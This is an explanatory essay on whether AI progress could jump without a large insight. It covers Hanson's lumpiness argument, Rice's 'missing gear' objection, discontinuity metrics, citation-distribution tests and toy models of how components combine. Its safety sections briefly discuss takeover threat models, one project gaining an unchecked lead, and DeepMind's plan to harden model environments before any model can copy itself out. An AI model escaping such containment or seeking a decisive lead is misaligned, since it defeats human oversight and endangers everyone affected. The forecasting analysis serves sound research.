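# Can AI progress jump without large insights? Lumpiness, thresholds and the "missing gear" argument

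## The question and its terms

The economist Robin Hanson calls innovation lumpy when a few big advances account for most of its value. In even innovation, the value comes from many small advances. Hanson holds that innovation is mostly even, in artificial intelligence (AI) as elsewhere, and therefore that no single AI project is likely to leap far ahead of the rest of the world. Issa Rice, who keeps a public wiki of notes on AI safety, noticed a gap in this reasoning, which is that an AI system's ability can jump even if no single improvement is large. In Issawiki's *Lumpiness*, Rice distinguishes two ways for progress to lack lumps. A system may need many small improvements and get a little better with each. Or it may need just as many but hardly get better until one of them takes it over a threshold and it suddenly gets much better, "like adding a missing gear".

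The forecast concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about what to measure, and Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) lists about a dozen definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Hanson is concerned with a local takeoff, in which one project gets far ahead of all others.

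An improvement is any single advance in ideas, data, engineering or hardware use that goes into an AI system. Lumpiness is the degree to which the total value of progress comes from a few large improvements. Nobody has fixed a cut-off. Rice wonders whether any unequal distribution counts as lumpy or only a thick-tailed one, in which very large values are far more common than in a bell curve. The exact cut-off matters little, because the dispute is about whether one idea accounts for a big share of the gain.

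### How to measure a jump

The technical name for a jump is a discontinuity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the usual definition in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the whole range of human mental work). A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level expected from the past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. For example, the record rating for chess programs jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress.

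AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* shows how to calculate the size of a jump. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and classes those of more than a hundred as "large". The chess jump of 2007 falls below the ten-year threshold.

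This yardstick doesn't work for metrics that start at zero. A metric that has always been zero has no past rate of progress to compare against, so its first positive value would count as infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts excludes such cases. A machine that does nothing until its last gear is added would therefore be counted only under a broader metric that was already changing, such as the work done by all machines.

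### Sudden, fast and concentrated

"Fast takeoff" may mean that AI ability will jump above its trend, that the whole process will take little time, or that one project will end up far ahead. Any of these can be true without the others.

Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, and Barnett's catalogue includes Hanson's argument that world output could then double on a timescale of months. But Hanson expects this growth to spread across the world rather than be concentrated. A jump need not favor one project either. *takes on takeoff*, an informal post on discontinuities, describes a technique that fails on small computers but starts to work on much larger ones. Many groups would have tried it independently, so several might jump at about the same time. A project might also pull ahead without a jump. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) points out that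 if progress is smooth but takes little calendar time, a company or government that keeps its work secret for a few months might gain a sufficient head start.

The confusion of sudden with fast is the hardest to shake off, and a small piece of algebra helps. Let *A* be a system's ability in some unit and *t* the time in years, with

*A*(*t*) = 10 / (10 − *t*).

Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate proportional to its square, *dA*/*dt* = *A*²/10, with *t* in years. It reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the tenth takes less than four days, and ability grows without limit as *t* approaches 10. Yet this curve, a hyperbola, has no jumps before year ten. The gain over a short enough interval is as small as one likes, and the same rule governs growth throughout.

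*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimeter away. It discusses Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes without any jump from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may even come sooner than an abrupt one, because AI helps develop further AI throughout a smooth takeoff but only near the end of an abrupt one.

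An observer who did not know the formula for the hyperbola could still report a jump in it. Ability reaches 10 by year nine, after an average gain of one unit a year, and reaches 20 six months later. If progress had continued in a straight line at the earlier average rate, that 10-unit gain would have taken ten years instead of half a year, so the observer would report a jump of nine and a half years.

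AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* shows much the same thing with real data, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate line-of-battle ships from 1637 to 1876. If one extends the past as a straight line or an exponential curve, there are eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years, the largest being 77 years for the iron-hulled *Warrior* in 1860. If one uses a hyperbola instead, no jump exceeds ten years, and *Warrior*'s shrinks to nine. But the comparison unfairly favors the hyperbola, because it reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869, and close to that date no ship, however large, could be much of a surprise. Real ships must soon have fallen below that curve. The data therefore do not settle whether *Warrior* was a jump, which depends on the trend a forecaster in 1859 should have drawn.

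Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what it is plotted against. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. It does not assume that they will rise smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems take over expert-level AI research, research effort may rise sharply. Capability could then jump when plotted against time but stay on its old curve when plotted against effort.

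A takeoff need not be smooth or abrupt throughout. In Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, Rice describes a mixed case in which progress stays smooth until AI has general intelligence somewhat below the human level, then crosses a threshold and becomes abrupt.

### Improvements, ability and effect

Anyone who claims that AI will jump needs to specify what will jump. Improvements to a system produce an ability, which might be measured by a broad set of tests. That ability has some effect on the world, in money earned, work done or power gained. Lumpiness is a property of the improvements, but a discontinuity may appear in the ability or only in the effect.

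*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines a clear historical example of a jump caused by a threshold, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but it could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles or so needed for a crossing. Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained speed and range, but ships still held the record for the fastest crossing. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew across in around 16 hours, at about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. Once aircraft had enough range, all their gains in speed since 1903 showed up in the record at once. Grace counts the flight among the jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, although the explanation does not require a large step in either speed or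 range.

AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold, and gives the example of a boat that improves steadily until it can reach the next island. AI forecasters rarely know where such thresholds are. A trend that has risen steadily for years can often be used to predict its level a year or two ahead fairly well. But readers of *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* most want to know which level corresponds to which event in the world, and the trend doesn't show that.

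Improvements may be even or lumpy, and the outcome may jump or not, which gives four combinations. All four are familiar from ordinary life.

| | No jump in the outcome | Jump in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Even improvements** | Learning to type: each week of practice adds a few words a minute. | Recalling a four-digit door code: three correct digits open nothing, and the fourth opens the door. |
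| **Lumpy improvements** | Planting one tree in a bare garden: a single decision accounts for nearly all the later shade, which grows a little every summer. | Swapping a bicycle for a car: the trip to work shrinks overnight. |

Whether the fourth digit of the door code was a large improvement depends on how we divide the credit. If each digit gets credit for whatever happened when it arrived, the fourth gets all the credit for opening the door and the other three get none. But the door needs all four digits, and any of them could have come last. It is more sensible to divide the credit equally, which makes the improvements even. Rice quotes Hanson's description of lumpy innovation, that "gain relative to effort varies over a wide range". This leaves open how to divide a gain that several efforts produced together, and Rice's objection is about such gains. If the size of an improvement meant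 the rise in ability when it arrived, every jump would come from a large improvement by definition.

As with the tree, a new AI technique may eventually produce most of the gain but still take a long time to scale up to the level of the best existing systems. In *takes on takeoff*, the case for sudden breakthroughs depends partly on whether this happens.

Lumpy improvements therefore don't always imply a jump, as the tree shows, and even improvements don't always rule one out, as the door code shows. Either inference might still hold for AI often enough to forecast with, but judging that requires evidence about how AI systems work and what has happened with other technologies. Rice argues only that even improvements are compatible with a jump. Hanson's forecast is about local takeoff, which also requires one project to make the jump well before the others and keep them from following.

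### Why the difference matters for safety

Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden matters most obviously because it affects how much warning people get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual takeoff as one in which people can test AI systems slightly below the human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board. A sudden takeoff gives little warning. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* adds that if change is smooth and slow enough, people may get used to each stage and fail to notice the danger. A jump would at least alert them, though perhaps too late to be of use.

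Smooth progress may also leave little time to prepare. Christiano has long been the best-known defender of a smooth takeoff. In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, set out in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he forecasts much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, and says the world should probably slow down now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a slower pace in September 2026 so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. This worry about speed would apply even if progress were perfectly smooth.

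Jumps bear more directly on whether safety methods carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. DeepMind plans to test its methods on each generation of models and extrapolate to the next. Engineers could then, for example, harden the closed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out. The plan still works after a sudden gain if the gain does not take a model from complete incapacity to reliable success in one step, if such gains are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, and if the gain stays within a narrow skill. A jump in general ability would break the plan, because all the tests would have been on systems of a different kind. According to *Continuity assumptions*, trends and alignment techniques (methods for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend) usually do not generalize across a sharp boundary. This is the larger part of why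 discontinuities matter, according to *takes on takeoff*.

The remaining stake is whether one company or government could gain a lead that nobody else can check. AI Impacts suggests that such a lead arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* treats this as less certain, because a few months of secrecy might be enough to gain that lead in a short but smooth takeoff. It adds that a jump helps its owner gain a decisive lead if it comes at AGI or immediately before it, but is mostly irrelevant to that question if it comes earlier.

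## The first view: a jump needs a large insight

Hanson's best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects one AI project to leap ahead of the world. He and Hanson have both mostly argued as if such a leap depended on whether a large insight remains to be found, meaning a single idea that accounts for a big share of the gain. In *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Rice quotes Hanson as granting that if one or two unexpected insights were enough for a far more capable general AI, a small team might build it and stay ahead long enough to matter. Hanson then names "the lumpiness and number of key insights" as the key dispute.

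The two sides draw different inferences from this. Hanson argues that there will be no leap because there will be no large insight, which follows only if a leap needs one. Rice's missing gear is an objection to that inference. Hanson's opponents argue that there will be a large insight and therefore a leap, but they could be right about the insight and still wrong about the leap if a large insight is not enough to produce one.

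### Hanson's argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated this on a shared blog in late 2008. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern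 software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, which he called lumpy design. It shrinks if competitors need inputs from one another, share standards, or can see enough of each other's work to copy it. Yudkowsky accepted all these factors but put more weight on others, such as how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought these other factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

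By 2018 Hanson regarded unusual lumpiness as the main possible reason to expect a local takeoff. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, contains a fuller case against such lumpiness. Hanson's example of innovation in general is the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Big ideas do occur, but they usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which smooths progress further. Computer science has followed much the same pattern so far, so Hanson expects it in AI by default.

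Someone could answer that AI researchers have found only small lumps because they have not yet reached the essential part of intelligence, which Hanson calls the mother lode. He thinks that believing in a mother lode means believing that intelligence is simple. The more pieces intelligence consists of, the smaller most of them must be, and Hanson favors 100,000 pieces over ten. His reason is that most of the value of what people learn at school or at work, and of what companies know, lies in many specific tools rather than in the most general ones. He compares the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its running time on a hundred of them. Someone who understood those hundred lines would know what the program was doing most of the time, but would still be far from understanding the whole program.

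Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is expected, on average, to take 200 years. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, there is about a 1 in 200 chance that it comes next year. If it depends on many small steps, the time needed might vary by only 10% either way, and researchers who are halfway there can tell that they are not close. In 2019 Hanson used this reasoning to argue that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks far too long, but he may still have been right about the size of the steps.

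Hanson also has a historical reason to expect a sudden speed-up in growth. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he considers innovation smooth but changes in how innovations arise and spread very lumpy. He counts four such changes: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Each of the last three multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 240. He forecasts a fifth within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. He thinks all four worked mainly by spreading innovations faster, and a better way of spreading ideas does not obviously favor one project over others.

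### The insight still to come

Yudkowsky thinks there are large ideas left to find. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His main example is Newton's calculus. He contrasts this with creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. In the end they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them reproduce. A person who understands addition can handle all these cases at once. He concludes that programmers who have insights into intelligence may gain discontinuous advantages over those who lack them.

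*Missing gear for intelligence*, another of Rice's pages, collects Yudkowsky's remarks on what these insights might be like. In one, he says that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the overall design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. His example of such an insight is the Bayes net, a diagram of how events affect one another's probability, which a program can use to reason about causes.

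Hanson spent years as an AI researcher and came away with the opposite impression. Papers usually had a diagram of the system's architecture, but the good systems seemed good because people had put a lot of work into them. He told AI Impacts that an experiment could settle this if people built systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, and measured how much each matters. An architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but will not decide who leads, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put whoever finds it far ahead. Hanson said evidence of gains that large would be the most obvious thing to change his mind.

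Steven Byrnes defends a recent version of the large-insight view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The post's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to the old scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance now think mainly about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In short, he disagrees with them because he expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that works more like the human brain, rather than from language models.

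Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core. Once a brain-like system does anything impressive that language models cannot do, he expects it to need only zero to thirty person-years of further work to become superintelligent. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, which puts the gap at millions of person-years. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful long before they match people at everything. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so most of the research would come before the system was useful. He also expects researchers to draw quickly on some 100,000 existing papers about the details of the brain once they understand the outline. Those papers would be an overhang, meaning finished work that people cannot use until something else is in place.

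The weak point in this argument is the inference that if the core is simple, little work remains. A thirty-page guide could probably explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get the models to their present level. AI Impacts considered a range of arguments for a large discontinuity in AI, and none convinced the group that one is more likely in AI than in other technologies, where large discontinuities are very rare. It regards the question as open.

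### Hanson's citation test

Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. In March 2018, Hanson replied by proposing a test. Researchers cite important papers more than minor ones, so in a field with unusually large advances, a few papers should attract an unusually large share of the citations. Most fields have nearly the same distribution of citations after adjusting for how much each field cites. If progress in machine learning were lumpier than in other fields, even if only in the previous five years, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers. Hanson expected its distribution to look like that of other fields.

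Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, reported the regularity this test relies on. They studied articles from fourteen disciplines, most of them published in 1999. Raw citation counts differ greatly between disciplines. For example, an article with 100 citations is about fifty times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when each article's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, the resulting scores follow nearly the same curve in every discipline. The curve is a lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve. Because the average score is 1 by construction, the variance σ² of that bell curve is enough to fix the whole shape. The overall estimate of σ² is 1.3, and the estimates for single disciplines and years run from 1.0 to 1.8.

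A lumpier field would have a larger σ². The sample includes one branch of computer science, cybernetics, whose σ² is 1.3, the same as the overall figure. Its most cited paper had 100 of the branch's roughly 6,000 citations, or 1.7%. Across all disciplines and years in the sample, the top paper's share ranges from 0.4% to 4.6%, which fits Hanson's remark that citations are "not that lumpy". But 704 cybernetics papers from 1999 are poor evidence about machine learning today.

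Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, ran a larger check on about 750,000 articles in 184 fields. They took the top 10% of all articles by rescaled citations and calculated the share of each field's articles in that group. If the curve were universal, every share would be close to 10%, and chance would put about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%. The actual number was 55. Crystallography had 7%, and paper and wood materials had 14%. Fields that deviated in 1999 had tended to deviate in the same direction in 1994, so chance explains only part of the differences.

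This weakens Hanson's premise but makes his test more promising, because identical curves in every field might suggest that citations don't reflect lumpiness at all. Waltman and colleagues suggest that the deviations may reflect real differences, since some fields may have a few highly influential papers and many minor ones. They also found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations over three years instead of ten, so anyone testing recent machine learning would have to compare it with other fields over an equally short period.

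Hanson noticed a way the test could fail. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better, and all fields would have the same curve even if some were lumpier than others. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence for it.

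*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) gives some reason to doubt that citations measure the size of an advance. In his model, some authors find a paper directly and others find it in another paper's reference list, so early citations bring later ones. Each paper also has a fixed "fitness", or appeal to readers. Fitness has a similar distribution in physics, mathematics and economics, but knowledge of a paper spreads differently across these fields. A citation count therefore reflects both a paper's appeal and the habits of its field, and neither is the same as the size of the advance.

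The regularity is also weakest among the most cited papers, where a large insight would show up. Golosovsky followed about 40,000 physics papers from 1984. The rescaled curves for the first six years coincide, but the later ones diverge in their tails. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) reports that the largest citation counts depart from the lognormal and follow a power law, which falls off more slowly. Hanson's 2018 claim about machine learning was a prediction. He suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant, and in 2019 he was still asking for more precise data on the lumpiness of advances in algorithms.

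### How lumpy is lumpy enough?

Rice raises a more basic objection on Issawiki. Power laws already seem lumpy, so Rice asks in what sense citations are not lumpy, and why a project would need unusual lumpiness to leap ahead if ordinary lumpiness might be enough.

In a lognormal distribution of citations with σ² = 1.3, the top 10% of papers get 44% of all citations and the bottom half get 13%. But the top 1% get only 12%, and in a field of ordinary size no single paper gets more than a few percent. For a local takeoff, the important comparison is between the largest single improvement and one project's usual lead over the next.

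Suppose AI needs 1,000 improvements whose gains simply add up, and researchers find 100 a year. If the average improvement is worth one unit, progress runs at about 100 units a year. Suppose also that the leading project is usually six months ahead of its nearest rival, a lead of 50 units. The table gives the typical size of the largest improvement under three distributions with the same average.

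| Distribution of gains | Largest of 1,000 | Share of the total | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed: bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 | 1.8 units | 0.2% | 1 week |
| Heavy-tailed: lognormal with σ² = 1.3 | 20 units | 2% | 10 weeks |
| Heavier-tailed: power law with exponent 1.5 | 43 units | 4.5% | 5 months |

A project that found the largest improvement and kept it secret would gain ten weeks under the lognormal and five months under the power law. Both gains are useful, but they are shorter than the six-month lead the leader already had. On these assumptions, the answer to Rice is that ordinary lumpiness is not enough to produce a jump.

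The answer changes if AI needs far fewer improvements. Suppose it needs only ten, and researchers find one a year. If the gains follow the same lognormal, the largest is typically worth 2.9 units, which is nearly a third of the total and almost three years of progress. The curve is as unequal as before, so a citation study could show that AI research is no lumpier than other fields even though one discovery might put a project years ahead. The study would not measure how many discoveries remain. Hanson's forecast depends at least as much on his belief that intelligence has a great many pieces, and citations give little support for that belief.

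The example also assumes that each improvement has a value of its own. If an improvement is useless until others are in place, one cannot draw its size from a distribution like this.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side. He argued that the program had discarded everything people knew about Go and got better, and that it had gained ability very fast without redesigning itself. Hanson replied that one big gain should not much change anyone's estimate of the overall distribution of gains, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates for earthquakes. He said two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

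The distributions in the table show how far this is right. Under the bell curve, a gain of 20 units is practically impossible, so a single one would rule that curve out, but Hanson already accepts that a few gains are much bigger than the rest. The chance that 1,000 improvements include at least one gain of 20 units or more is 50% under the lognormal and 88% under the power law, so seeing one favors the power law by less than two to one. The chance of at least two is 15% under the lognormal and 63% under the power law, so seeing at least two favors the power law by about four to one. Selection also weakens the evidence, because people discuss AlphaGo Zero for being so striking, and the most striking result in many years will be large under any heavy-tailed distribution.

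Hanson told AI Impacts that the original AlphaGo looked like a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He also recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo was above trend when plotted against time but on trend when plotted against computing power. If that is correct, much of the apparent jump came from using more hardware. Experienced researchers can also list the simplifying assumptions that make Go easier than other tasks, so success at it is limited evidence about general ability.

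### When a large insight produces no jump

Even if Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right that there is a large insight to find, AI might improve without a jump. *Secret sauce for intelligence* suggests that a shortage of hardware could be one reason. Researchers might learn the essentials of intelligence early but lack the computing power to run it cheaply, so ability would rise only as fast as hardware improved. The basement scenario assumes that a small team has all the computing power it needs. But if the first brain-like systems needed a thousand times as much computing as a brain to match top experts, companies with large data centers would probably build them long before a small team could.

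The first version might also be weak. Suppose existing systems improve by 20% a year, and a new approach starts at a tenth of their ability but improves by 50% a year. The new approach catches up after a little over ten years. The best available ability then grows by 50% a year instead of 20%. The trend bends upward but does not jump, even though nearly all later progress comes from the new approach. If researchers can combine an immature version with language models, the bend may come earlier and be gentler. Byrnes expects a jump because he thinks the new approach will need very little work to get past this weak stage.

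Researchers may have found the large insight already. Rice connects this possibility with "prosaic AI", the idea that methods much like today's can produce human-level AI. One candidate is the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Its main idea is simple, and companies have spent years enlarging and refining the systems that use it. If the transformer is the insight, it gives no leading project an advantage over the others, because they all use it already.

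If rivals copy an insight quickly, ability may still jump, but there will be no local takeoff. Hanson's 2008 list of things that keep competitors level includes information leaks. He thinks farming and industry produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life mainly because information leaked more easily by then. A simple insight is especially hard to keep secret, since a single employee who changes jobs can take it along. If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core, a small team may find it more easily, but anyone who hears about it will also be able to reproduce it more easily.

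Yudkowsky answers that copying may be too slow. In a passage that Rice quotes in *Missing gear for intelligence*, the leading AI is only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor, but it grows so fast that those seven days become a "technological gulf". The leader wins because of its rapid growth after the last step, even if that step was small. Rice infers that Yudkowsky's argument does not need the last step to be a huge conceptual breakthrough, but finds his writings ambiguous about whether he expects one.

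## The second view: a small last part can unlock the whole

The simplest explanation of how AI could jump without a large insight is Rice's missing gear. This is a last part that may be small, cheap and easy to think of, but the other parts do almost nothing without it.

In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence may resemble a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA but differ enormously in what they have achieved. He considered this only a light hint, since the two lineages separated long enough ago for many changes to build up. In a passage that Rice quotes in *Missing gear for intelligence*, he also grants that evolution can't literally have been one gear short, because every ancestor had to work well enough to survive. Engineers don't have this constraint and can keep parts for years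 before they have a working machine.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky makes this argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he responds to Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a precursor but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. He replies that a precursor may contain 19 of the 20 critical insights without having 95% of the later system's intelligence.

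Yudkowsky gives several examples. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it consisted mostly of techniques and chips that were already in use. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, led to the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not prototypes that flew 80% slower. He also asks for an example of a company that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and grew to a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that was one idea short of Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

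Bitcoin is a better example than Amazon. A company's market value depends on beating its rivals, so a store almost as good as Amazon might have gone bankrupt anyway, and its failure would be weak evidence about how well it worked. But a currency that lets people spend the same coin twice is nearly worthless, however clever the rest of its design is. Yudkowsky argues only that a precursor could have 95% of the code and little of the effect. That possibility refutes the claim that effects must follow technology smoothly, but it doesn't establish that AI will develop this way.

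### The gear and its neighbors

A missing gear is easy to confuse with two other reasons to expect a jump, a large insight and a payoff threshold. A large insight accounts for a big share of the gain by itself, whereas the gain from a missing gear comes from combining it with the other parts. A payoff threshold can produce a jump even when no part is missing. For example, the aircraft that could not yet cross the Atlantic were complete machines that lacked only range.

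Rice orders three of these ideas by how general they are. The most specific is "understanding is discontinuous", in which the last piece has to do with understanding. The missing gear is more general, because the last piece can be any structurally distinct part. The payoff threshold is the most general, because it assumes only that something happens when a system crosses some line. Rice's example is an AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but can automate some part of the work at 35, so the first project to reach 35 can outgrow the others. Alternatively, many teams might have such an AI, and one might be the first to realize what it could do for its own research.

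Rice is unsure whether the missing gear and the payoff threshold are logically equivalent. They overlap, since adding the missing gear also takes a system across a threshold, but they would look different to someone testing the system. If ability grows smoothly toward a payoff threshold, tests will show it rising even if nobody knows where the threshold is. But tests of a whole system that lacks a gear may show almost no ability until the gear is added.

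Rice notes that "missing gear" is somewhat ambiguous about whether the last piece is big or small, and Yudkowsky's remarks are ambiguous in the same way. He writes that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but lack what people normally learn from one another. This sounds like a small last part. But he adds that such shallow "software" would not take long to redevelop, compared with the secrets of computational neuroscience, which sounds like a large insight. His comments on AlphaGo are also ambiguous, since he may regard it as a jump without a breakthrough or as a breakthrough in architecture. The argument is an objection to Hanson only if the last piece is small, because a big one is incompatible with evenly sized improvements.

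### Twenty equal parts

Suppose an AI system has twenty parts, all equally hard to find, and researchers find one a month. The effort is even, but how the system's output changes over time depends on how the parts combine.

A system might have 20 parts, with one finished each month. If their values add equally, each part contributes 5% of the final output. If the system needs every part, output is zero until month 20. If each missing part halves output, the system produces 1/2^(20 − *m*) of its final level with *m* parts in place.

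| Parts in place | Values add | Each missing part halves output | System needs every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 75% | 3% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 25% | 0 |
| 19 | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the halving rule, output doubles every month from the start, so the last part doesn't break the exponential trend. Anyone who plotted output on a logarithmic scale would have predicted the final doubling. The last part can still look like a missing gear, because nineteen parts give only half the output and the last adds about as much as all the others together. But only someone who drew a straight line would report a jump. The average gain up to month 19 was about 2.6 percentage points a month, so the last 50 points would count as 19 months of progress in one.

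Yudkowsky's remark about 19 insights out of 20 is therefore true under the halving rule, even though there is no jump. Complementarity, the degree to which each component's value depends on the others being present, does not produce a jump unless the last part also matters more than the earlier ones did. If each of the first 19 parts doubles output and the twentieth multiplies it by 100, the last month brings as much progress as 6.6 ordinary months. In the extreme case, the system needs every part, so no effect is visible until the twentieth is added.

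In the extreme case, a system has no useful ability until the last part is added, so the size of the jump can be judged only on a broader measure. AI Impacts considers the argument that AGI may have no useful half-finished versions, just as half a word processor is no use to a writer. It answers that an important new ability should still show up in a broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, because people were probably already pursuing the same ends by other means.

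We can check this with the twenty parts. Suppose an older technology already does the same work at 5% of the new system's final level. If the new system needs every part, the best available output goes from 5% to 100% in month 20, and the broader measure jumps twentyfold. Under the halving rule, the new system overtakes the old one in month 16 and then doubles four more times. The broader measure still climbs steeply, but the climb takes four months, so people can see it happening.

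### From the average to the weakest part

Economists have a formula that covers the cases between these extremes. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the quality of *n* equally important components. Output is then

*Y* = [(*x*₁^*r* + *x*₂^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*) / *n*]^(1/*r*).

The exponent *r* determines how well one component can make up for another. When *r* is 1, output is the ordinary average, and a one-point gain in any component raises output by the same amount. As *r* approaches 0, output approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all the components, and doubling one component has the same proportional effect however good the others are. As *r* falls toward minus infinity, output approaches the quality of the weakest component, and improving any other component no longer helps. Economists call this the constant-elasticity formula because the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1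 − *r*), is the same at every level of output. σ is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the weakest component.

A system with 19 components at full quality and one at zero therefore produces 95% of full output at *r* = 1, 60% at *r* = 0.1, and nothing at *r* = 0 or below.

Now take a system with four components, at 10, 80, 85 and 90, and suppose engineers raise the first to 80.

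| How the components combine | *r* | Output before | Output after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 66 | 84 | 1.3 times |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 84 | 1.7 times |
| Weak links (σ = 0.3) | −2.3 | 18 | 83 | 4.6 times |
| Weakest part only | −∞ | 10 | 80 | 8 times |

In the bottom row, repairing one component raises output eightfold. The second component, at 80, then becomes the limit, and further work on the first does not raise output.

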